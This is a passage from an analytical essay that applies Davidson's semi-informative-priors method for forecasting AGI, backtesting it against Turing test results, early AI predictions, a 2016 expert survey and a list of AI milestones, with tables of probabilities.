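Davidson at first thought this reweighting was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example with a red button. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button is dead and a 50% chance that each press has a one in two chance of making a sound. He refuses to change these weights, so he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound. This implies a 42% chance (0.75³) of silence through three presses, and so a 58% chance of hearing something. Yet he also believes there is a 50% chance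 that the button will never make a sound. Someone could offer him a set of bets, each fair by his own numbers, that together would be certain to lose him money. After one silent press, he should raise the chance that the button is dead to two-thirds, which removes the contradiction.

The initial weights must not already reflect the failures, or the forecaster will count them twice. Update rules that start late have an advantage in the reweighting. In one of Davidson's comparisons, a calendar-year rule starting in 1956 and the evolution anchor, which counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, begin with equal weight. By 2020 the evolution anchor's weight has risen to 55%, because it ruled out AGI for almost the whole period and so the absence of AGI hardly counts against it. Some of this gain may be hindsight, since Davidson chose the anchor's starting point in 2020, when he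 already knew that nobody had built AGI with less compute. If somebody had proposed the rule in 1956, the gain would reflect a successful prediction.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

Every update rule described so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. To allow for the possibility that it never will, Davidson treats "AGI is impossible" as one more rule, which gives success a chance of zero in every trial. Since this rule fits a run of failures perfectly, it gains weight every year that AGI doesn't arrive. The table shows what happens when it starts with 20% of the weight and a calendar-year rule has the rest.

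| First-trial probability | Weight on impossible in 2020 | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight on impossible | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Beyond a certain point, more initial optimism lowers the forecast, because the failures then mainly raise the probability that AGI is impossible. Under these assumptions, the forecast peaks at about 8.2%, when the first-trial probability is about 1/33. The failures alone capped the forecast at 20%, so a modest initial doubt about feasibility cuts the highest possible forecast by more than half.

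Davidson thinks the initial doubt should be small because most experts consider AGI feasible, and he uses 10% for his central estimate. Part of that 10% covers the possibility that AGI is feasible but has so many independent parts that a century of work would have almost no chance of success.

### How the final estimates fit together

Davidson's three estimates combine all these choices. The weights in the table are the initial ones, before reweighting.

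| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
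| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

He rounds the first two results for 2036 to 1% and 8%. (His detailed list of inputs gives 11% growth for the researcher-year rule in the high estimate. That would produce about 17%, while the 16% in the table reproduces his 18%.)

Readers can recompute the central estimate from the formulas. The 30% compute weight consists of 5% for the exchange rate between research and compute, 10% for the lifetime anchor and 15% for the evolution anchor.

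| Update rule | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Forecast for 2036 | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, exchange rate | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolution anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
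| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total is about 7.4%, close to the 7.3% and 7.5% that Davidson gives in different places. The evolution anchor contributes more than any other rule, although it starts with only 15% of the weight. Removing it and scaling up the other weights to total 100% would lower the forecast to about 5.5%.

Reweighting hardly affects the low estimate, because its update rules all implied at least a 90% chance of no AGI by 2020. The high estimate depends on a late start date as well as a high first-trial probability. It would fall from 18% to about 14% if its calendar-year and researcher-year rules started in 1956.

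Davidson considers both ends of the range quite extreme, because each depends on several separate choices that push the result in the same direction. The reviewer who wanted more attention to the order of events was less comfortable with the range. He suspected that ten able people would think of relevant factors the report had missed, and he would not have bet money on its conclusions.

The reviewer also objected to merging the rules into one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, but people may reasonably treat them differently when the stakes are high. Suppose a funder has five equally credible views about AGI, four implying that it is far away and one that it is near. Paying for safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while keeping the money is worth 1 either way. Paying is worth 3/5 on average, so a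 funder who maximises the average keeps the money. The reviewer preferred to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best choice the funder could have made. That regret is 1 for paying and 2 for keeping the money, so his rule recommends paying. A funder who knows only that the blended probability is 20% can calculate the average, but cannot tell whether the five views disagree or all imply 20%.

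## The Turing test as a check on the method

Researchers can test Davidson's formulas on goals that AI systems have already reached, though they can't yet compare his AGI forecast with the outcome. Davidson suggested a test of this kind, called a backtest, as possible future research. It would collect things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and check whether the method's probabilities would have matched how often they came true. He did not run one, and nobody seems to have published one for the Turing test.

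The Turing test is a natural place to start, because Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, six years before Davidson's count of AI research begins, and researchers have since dated the first passes using controlled trials. But "the Turing test" covers many tests, some much easier to pass than others.

### What Turing proposed and predicted

Turing began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. In the version that became standard, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "can machines think?"

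He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, notes that these figures belong to the prediction and not to the criterion. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, express the prediction as a 30% pass rate by 2000. Guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could fulfil the prediction while interrogators still did much better than chance.

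Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that Turing did not say whether the interrogators should be laypeople or experts, how much the participants should know about each other, or whether anyone should have an incentive to answer correctly.

The number of participants also matters. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one of each and decides which is which. Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for machines, because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person. In a two-party test, an interrogator who calls every witness human would pass every machine. The three-party test prevents this error because she knows that exactly one witness is human.

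### Early claims of a pass

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced a third of the judges at a London event in five-minute conversations. This fulfilled Turing's prediction fourteen years late, but the chatbot was still far from indistinguishable from a person. The persona also gave judges a reason to excuse odd answers. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the futurist Ray Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

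Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, were stronger candidates. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which proposes a test based on group conversation, objects that such a game mainly measures whether a bot can briefly deceive someone.

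Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of more controlled tests. In the first, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best set of instructions, while human witnesses passed in 66%. The older GPT-3.5 passed in 20%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%.

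A year later, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a two-party test with five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Jones and Bergen called this the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a two-player test. That is right if the pass mark is 50%, but not if a machine has to seem human as often as people do, because GPT-4 fell thirteen percentage points short of that rate.

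### The three-party trials

The clearest pass is reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. In each round, the interrogator used a split screen to question a human witness and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person.

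The language models received one of two prompts, or written instructions. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human in the 1,023 games. The last column adds up the wins and losses from the two groups.

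| AI system | Students | Prolific participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

A score near 50% could also mean that the interrogators were not trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out, since it would also have scored about 50% if they had been guessing. Guessing also would not explain why interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

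A 30% pass mark is also a poor measure of progress, because ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, nearly reaches it. The Prolific participants picked ELIZA as the human in 27% of games, so they were right 73% of the time, close to the 70% in Turing's prediction. This holds even though some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, an impression that people in the 1960s could not have had.

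A sceptic might credit the pass to whoever wrote the persona, which Jones and Bergen had picked after trying five prompts and seven models. They reply that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. The objection matters less for dating the milestone than for judging whether a pass is evidence of intelligence, because a system that could pass existed in 2025 whoever deserves the credit.

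### Longer and stricter tests

Five minutes is short, and the typical game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose it as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models therefore passed again.

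Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to make the test harder by running it in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data. They predicted in advance that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. In 36 games, the judges' final choice was correct 17 times and incorrect 16 times, and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right.

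The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, so there was less questioning than the length suggests. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for how often judges were right runs from about a third to about two-thirds of the time. The model did well in Finnish, but the result does not establish that judges cannot tell the difference.

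Better interrogators might still expose the machines. In the five-minute games, people mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange or used known tricks for overriding a model's instructions, but few people tried either. Segersven also took part in an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear or training discipline convincingly. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers, practice with feedback and conversations of an hour or more.

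The best-known strict version of the test comes from a $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil says that a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and Kapor says that none will. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

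The ranking is a demanding condition because even a computer that no judge could tell from the people would have only an even chance of finishing in the top two of four, or somewhat better with ties. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

The bet is still open. In May 2026, the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* that Kurzweil still gives 2029 as the date when a machine will pass the Turing test, though he now thinks it may be too cautious. He evidently does not think the trials so far have settled the matter.

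### What the method would have forecast

The calculations from here on apply Davidson's formulas to these dates and are not his own. They take 2025, the year of the three-party result, as the date of the pass. Counting calendar years from 1956, as Davidson does, makes 2025 the 69th trial. With one virtual success, the chance of a pass within m trials is m/(N − 1 + m), so a forecaster in 1956 would have given a pass by 2025 a probability of

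69/(299 + 69) = 19% at a first-trial probability of 1/300, or 69/(99 + 69) = 41% at 1/100.

Neither figure looks bad. The picture is different for someone who applied the method at the end of 2020, after 64 years without a pass. She would have given a pass in the next five years a probability of

5/(299 + 64 + 5) = 1.4% at 1/300, or 5/(99 + 64 + 5) = 3.0% at 1/100.

A higher starting probability could not have raised this forecast much. Even if a forecaster had been almost certain in 1956 that a machine would pass the test the following year, the 64 failures would have limited her forecast to 5/69, or 7.2%. Starting the count in 1950, when Turing proposed the test, barely changes the results.

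Counting research effort or computing power instead of years helps somewhat. The next table assumes, as Davidson's AGI forecast does, that the number of researcher-years grows by 11% a year and that one doubling of total research is worth five doublings of the largest training run. For compute, the five years run from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

| Kind of trial | Pass by 2025, counting from 1956: 1/300 | The same: 1/100 | Pass in 2021–2025, seen from 2020: 1/300 | The same: 1/100 |
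|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 19% | 41% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Researcher-years | 36% | 63% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Compute | 43% | 70% | 6.7% | 11% |

The compute-based forecast does best because training runs grew so fast in those five years. But a forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict that growth, which Davidson's cautious projection expected to take sixteen years. Even if she had predicted it exactly, she would have thought a pass by 2025 unlikely.

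### How much one pass can show

The model assigned a 1.4% chance to an event that has now happened. This counts against the model only to the extent that a rival model assigned the event a higher probability. At 1/300, the probability of a pass never exceeds 0.33% in any single year or 1.6% in any five-year period, so the probability for that date would have been low whenever the pass came.

The different starting probabilities can serve as competing hypotheses. A pass in year 69 requires 68 years of failure followed by a success. The table gives the chance of the 68 failures, of the success that follows, and of both together.

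| First-trial probability | No pass in the first 68 years | Pass in year 69, given those failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.021% |
| 1/50 | 42% | 0.85% | 0.355% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 0.60% | 0.353% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 0.27% | 0.221% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 0.094% | 0.088% |

The last column measures how well each starting probability predicted the date. The date of the pass favours 1/100 over 1/300 by only about 1.6 to 1, and over 1/1000 by about 4 to 1. The long period of failure favours lower starting probabilities and the eventual success favours higher ones, so the two largely offset each other. Someone who began with equal weight on 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000 should now give them about 53%, 33% and 13%.

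A starting probability of about 1/70 fits the result best, but it makes the result less than 1.7 times as likely as 1/300 does. Laplace's rule makes the result about 11 times less likely than 1/300 does, because it implies a pass decades earlier. A single pass refutes outright only the assumption that no machine could ever pass, so a forecaster who gave that possibility some weight should now give it none.

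All these rivals share the same basic model, though. Someone who had followed language models closely in 2020 and gave a pass by 2025 a 30% chance would have assigned it about 22 times the probability that the forecaster at 1/300 did. One pass is therefore weak evidence about which starting probability to use, but it can be strong evidence about whether the method leaves out useful information. How strong depends on what informed people actually predicted beforehand, since a figure chosen in hindsight proves nothing.

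People are interested in checking the method on the Turing test because machines have now passed it, so the choice of test relies on hindsight. If somebody in 2020 had listed twenty unrelated goals and given each a 1.4% chance of being achieved within five years, the chance of at least one success would have been 24%, or about 50% with fifty goals. A proper check requires a list that includes the failures and a method that allows for one advance achieving several goals at once.

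### Whether the test deserved a higher starting probability

The starting probabilities of 1/300 and 1/100 come from Davidson's work on AGI, which is a harder goal than passing the Turing test. AGI could hold a conversation, so it could presumably pass the test with suitable instructions. Passing the test by any given date is therefore at least as likely as reaching AGI by that date, and the forecaster should start with a probability at least as high as the one for AGI.

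Davidson's reference classes give some idea of how much higher the first-trial probability should be for the Turing test than for AGI. His classes of transformative technologies, which held the AGI figure below about 1/100, don't apply here because a program that chats like a person need not transform work or society. That leaves the class of ambitious technologies. Davidson lowered his estimate for that class to 1/300 partly because AGI might be unusually hard. This concern is much weaker for a five-minute conversation, although the failed projects missing from his list remain a problem. A figure between 1/100 and 1/50 seems defensible. At 1/50, the chance of a pass by 2025 rises to 58% as seen from 1956, but only to 4.2% as seen from 2020.

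This argument may also rely partly on hindsight. Under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, a computer that passes "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". In *The Singularity Is Near*, which AI Impacts summarises in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil likewise expects a pass once hardware and software can fully emulate human intelligence. A forecaster who shared that view would have given the test and AGI almost the same starting probability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, but he says so after machines have passed it.

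### One forecast for every version of the test

The first-trial probability and the initial weight on the goal being impossible are the inputs most likely to differ from one goal to another. But Davidson doubted that his way of choosing inputs would respond to minor changes in the goal.

The versions of the Turing test differ in this way. The next table applies the same two starting probabilities to each version, again counting calendar years from 1956.

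| Version | Pass reported | Chance of a pass by that year at 1/300 | At 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, 30% of judges fooled | 2014 | 16% | 37% |
| Two-party, five minutes, judged human half the time | 2024 | 19% | 41% |
| Three-party, five minutes | 2025 | 19% | 41% |
| Three-party, fifteen minutes | 2026 | 19% | 41% |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet, two-hour interviews | Open; deadline 2029 | 20% | 42% |

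The percentages differ only because the dates differ. For any single year, the method gives a five-minute chat and a two-hour interview the same probability unless the forecaster changes an input, and Davidson's reference classes give her no basis for changing it. No record of past projects shows how much harder it is to imitate a person for two hours than for five minutes. If she guesses that the bet's version should take twice as long to achieve, the starting probability falls from 1/100 to about 1/199, and the chance of a pass by 2029 falls from 42% to 27%. Her guess would change the forecast more than the difference between the dates in the table does.

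The definition matters most when checking the method's record, because the pass can be dated to 2014 or 2025, or judged not to have happened. The choice makes little difference to the comparison of starting probabilities, since a pass in 2014 would favour 1/100 over 1/300 by about 1.7 to 1 instead of 1.6 to 1. It matters much more for the forecast made in 2020. If the pass came in 2014, there was nothing left to forecast. If it came in 2025, it happened even though the forecast gave it a low probability, and if it has not happened yet, the low forecast has been right so far.

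### Forecasts that people made at the time

If Turing's prediction of about fifty years is read as a median wait, it corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/51. That is almost the highest value Davidson thought he could justify for AGI.

Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date a machine would pass the Turing test in 1999. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости, in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), quotes him as recalling that Stanford responded with a conference of a thousand people, who thought a machine would pass, but only in about a hundred years. By the end of 1999 there had been 43 failures, so the method would have given a median remaining wait of 342 years with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 142 years with 1/100. Both are longer than the audience's estimate, which the method would have matched with a first-trial probability of about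 1/58.

The method would also have given Kapor the better odds when he and Kurzweil published the rules of their bet in April 2002. Counting failures to the end of 2001, it gives a pass by the end of 2029 a probability of 7.5% at 1/300 and 16% at 1/100, or odds against Kurzweil of about 12 to 1 and 5 to 1. Kapor argued instead that a computer would not understand subtle human experiences and emotions, but social and emotional questions were among those that interrogators asked most often in the trials machines have passed.

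Kurzweil's forecast looks good so far, but it is one of many. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. People most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Among so many forecasts, some will be nearly right by luck. A forecaster in 1999 had no reliable way to tell that Kurzweil's date deserved more trust than the others.

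By 2025, forecasters had much more evidence to use. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus whether an AI would pass the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. At the end of October 2025, the site's forecasters put the chance at 85%. On a similar question about a long test with informed, adversarial judges, their median date for an AI passing was May 2029.

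The method counts 69 failures at the two-hour test by the end of 2025. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gives a 4/372, or 1.1%, chance of a pass by the end of 2029. With 1/100, the chance is 2.3%. Raising 1.1% to 85% would require evidence about 500 times as probable if a pass is coming by then as if it is not. The forecasters had seen machines pass the five-minute test, but the method does not count that as even a partial success at the two-hour test.

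## How the method does on a wider set of AI milestones

Passing a single test barely helps to separate one starting probability from another, so a proper check of the method needs a whole list of goals. Besides the list from 1920, Davidson suggested gathering technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then working out what share of them came true. He also suggested listing goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI research and counting how often researchers achieve them. Nobody seems to have carried out any of these three checks. The calculations below are not Davidson's own, but they apply his formulas to two lists that other people wrote in advance and to one list made in hindsight.

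### What a fair test needs

A fair list must predate the outcomes, keep the unmet goals, and be worded precisely enough for a later reader to judge whether each goal was met. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives examples of old forecasts that are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but did not say whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to check.

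A fair test should also compare the method's accuracy with that of a simple alternative on the same events, because any forecaster can build a good record by predicting easy things.

### Four predictions from 1958

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published four predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In the same period, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

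None of the four predictions had come true by 1968. A forecaster who used Davidson's method at the end of 1957, after one year of failure, would have given each prediction a 3.2% chance of coming true within ten years at a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 9.1% at 1/100. If the four were independent, the chance that none would come true was 88% or 68%, respectively. Laplace's rule would have given each an 83% chance. On this list, the method did clearly better than both Laplace's rule and two of the best-informed people in the field.

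The longer record fits the higher starting probability better. By 2026 the method gives each prediction a 19% chance at 1/300 and 41% at 1/100, so the expected number of successes among the four is 0.7 or 1.6. Machines have achieved two. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. The music prediction may count as a third, though critics disagree. Four loosely worded predictions are weak evidence, but their ten-year deadline was precise, and all four missed it.

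### The 32 tasks of the 2016 survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has a longer and more precise list. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues asked machine learning researchers when tasks would become feasible, including transcribing speech, playing Atari games and writing a top-forty hit. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of feasibility to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

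In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked 32 of the narrower tasks in February 2023. Because of the one-year allowance, he looked at forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI systems had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks and put the true number between 7 and 15 with 90% confidence. He estimated from the experts' median answers that they had expected about nine.

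The method does far worse on the wider set of milestones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 60 failures since 1956, it gives each task a chance of 5.5/(299 + 60 + 5.5), or 1.5%. The table compares this with other forecasts of the same tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better.

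| Forecast for the 32 tasks | Chance per task | Successes expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method at 1/300 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The method at 1/100 | 3.3% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| The method at the highest possible starting probability | 8.4% | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| The same 28% for every task | 28% | 9 | 0.22 |
| The experts' medians | Varies by task | About 9 | 0.19 |
| Outcome | | 10 | |

A forecaster who declared all 32 tasks impossible would have scored 0.31, hardly worse than the method's score at 1/300. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raises the expected number of successes only to about 0.9 at 1/300 and 1.7 at 1/100. The low end of Levermore's range is seven successes, which is still well above anything the method can produce when it starts counting from 1956.

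The experts' advantage lies mostly in their sense of the general pace. A forecaster who knew only that the experts expected nine successes, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts' knowledge of which tasks would come first improved this to 0.19, or to 0.21 in Levermore's other published version. A different verdict on a single task can change the score by as much as that improvement. Levermore argues that the experts did know which areas would advance fastest, because randomly swapping their forecasts among the tasks raised the score to 0.31. But he swapped them only once. With his rounded probabilities, the average over many swaps would be about 0.27, so the flat 28% forecast, at 0.22, is a harder benchmark to beat.

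Much of the method's failure on this list comes from the start date. Hardly anyone was trying to write a hit song by computer in 1960, so counting every year since 1956 as a failed attempt overstates the evidence against success. If serious work on these tasks began in, say, 2012, and the first-trial probability was 1/10, the expected number of successes would be 9.5. Those inputs fit because they could be chosen with hindsight. Nobody could have derived them from Davidson's reference classes in 2016, although he did say that narrower goals need their own inputs.

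The list may also favour tasks that are achieved quickly, since a survey of near-term progress is more useful if some of its tasks look likely to be done within a decade.

### Eleven milestones since 1956

The next table covers better-known goals over a longer period. The count starts in 1956, or when sustained work on the goal began, if that was later.

| Milestone | Start | Reached | Events that fix the dates |
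|---|---|---|---|
| An important new theorem proved by machine | 1956 | 1996 | AI research begins; McCune's program proves the Robbins conjecture |
| Champion-level chess | 1956 | 1997 | AI research begins; Deep Blue beats Kasparov |
| Champion-level Go | 1968 | 2016 | Albert Zobrist writes a Go program; AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| Accurate protein structure prediction | 1972 | 2020 | Christian Anfinsen's Nobel lecture on how sequence determines structure; AlphaFold 2's results in the CASP14 contest |
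| Driverless taxis open to the public | 1987 | 2020 | Europe's Prometheus project begins; Waymo opens driverless rides in Phoenix |
| Five-minute, three-party Turing test | 1956 | 2025 | AI research begins; Jones and Bergen's trial |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2019 | 2025 | Researchers propose the IMO Grand Challenge; systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach the gold standard |
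| Two-hour Turing test under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | 1956 | Not yet | AI research begins |
| A household robot that does ordinary chores in any home | 1966 | Not yet | Work begins on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute |
| A car that drives itself wherever a person can | 1987 | Not yet | The Prometheus project begins |
| AGI | 1956 | Not yet | AI research begins |

Several of these dates depend on how the milestone is defined. The Robbins conjecture mattered mainly to specialists, so a stricter reader could date the milestone to the 2020s, when language models began proving open conjectures. Driverless taxis count as reached in 2020 only because the milestone doesn't require a minimum number of cities. A car that can drive anywhere is a separate milestone, which nobody has achieved.

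The rows were also chosen with hindsight, and the list leaves out goals that researchers quietly gave up, so it gives an optimistic picture even though it includes four unmet goals.

### An estimate that counts the unmet goals

A simple way to include unmet goals is to divide the number of successes by the total years of effort on every goal, whether or not anybody reached it. The seven successes took 40, 41, 48, 48, 33, 69 and 6 years, or 285 in all. Counting to the end of 2026, researchers have spent another 70, 60, 39 and 70 years on the other four, or 239 in all. The average yearly chance of success is therefore

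7/(285 + 239) = 7/524, or about 1/75.

Including the unmet goals lowers the estimate by nearly half, since leaving them out would give 7/285, or about 1/41. The result does not depend on the length of a trial, because seven successes in 524 years is the same rate as seven in 6,288 months. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) try to correct a flaw in the naive use of Laplace's rule to estimate an event's probability from its past occurrences.

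The 1/75 figure is an average over the whole effort, while Davidson's first-trial probability applies to the first year, after which the chance falls. Fitting his curve with one virtual success to the same eleven goals gives a first-trial probability of about 1/65. Both estimates are somewhat above 1/100, the top of his preferred range for AGI, and four to five times his central value of 1/300.

Adding two or three goals, each pursued since 1956 without success, would bring the average down to 1/100, so anyone who can think of a few such failures missing from the list has no reason to reject that figure. Defending 1/300 on this evidence would take about 23 more goals. AGI is probably harder than most of the other ten goals, which is a separate reason to use a lower starting estimate for AGI. The start dates matter less. Counting the Olympiad from 1956 instead of 2019 adds 63 years and changes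 the estimate from 1/75 to 1/84.

The same calculation on the 2016 survey gives very different rates depending on whether it includes the years before the survey. If the ten successes came on average halfway through the five and a half years after the survey, researchers spent about 150 task-years to achieve them, a rate of 1/15. Including the sixty years before the survey raises the total to about 2,070 task-years and lowers the rate to 1/207. The lower rate is misleading, even though it is close to Davidson's range, because Grace and her colleagues asked only about tasks that AI systems had not yet mastered, which excludes any successes from those sixty years.

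### Where the successes fall in the distribution

The next table shows how early each success came by the method's estimates. It gives the probability, calculated from the start of the effort, of success by the year the goal was met. For unmet goals, it gives the probability of success by the end of 2026.

| Milestone | Years of effort | At 1/300 | At 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 6 | 2% | 6% |
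| Driverless taxis | 33 | 10% | 25% |
| Important theorem | 40 | 12% | 29% |
| Chess | 41 | 12% | 29% |
| Go | 48 | 14% | 33% |
| Protein structure | 48 | 14% | 33% |
| Five-minute Turing test | 69 | 19% | 41% |
| Car that drives anywhere | 39, not yet | 12% | 28% |
| Household robot | 60, not yet | 17% | 38% |
| Two-hour Turing test | 70, not yet | 19% | 41% |
| AGI | 70, not yet | 19% | 41% |

If the method is well calibrated, then over many goals about a tenth should succeed before the 10% point of their distributions, another tenth between the 10% and 20% points, and so on. All the successes here must fall in the lower part, because nobody has worked on any of these goals for more than 70 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a success above the 19% point would have to come after 2026, so clustering at the low end is not by itself evidence of error.

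The method should be judged by how many goals have been reached at all. If 1/300 is well calibrated, about 19 of a hundred goals that researchers took up in 1956 should be reached by the end of 2026. At 1/100, about 41 should be. Adding up the chances for the eleven goals, each from its own start date, gives 1.7 expected successes at 1/300 and 3.8 at 1/100, compared with seven actual successes.

The method also fits the timing within each effort poorly. The Olympiad was the only goal on the list achieved within thirty years of work starting, although researchers have worked on each of the other ten for longer than that. At the best-fitting probability of 1/65, the method gives each of those ten a 32% chance of success in its first thirty years. If they were independent, the chance that none would succeed in that time would be about 2%, or about 7% at a probability of 1/100. This supports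 the objection to a constant chance of success, but the evidence is modest because goals achieved quickly rarely become famous and so are less likely to be on the list.

### How far to trust the experts

The experts' good score in 2023 covers short-term forecasts about narrow tasks. Levermore doubts that it is good evidence of how accurate their longer-term forecasts will be. He found that AI had advanced faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics, so their errors partly cancelled out.

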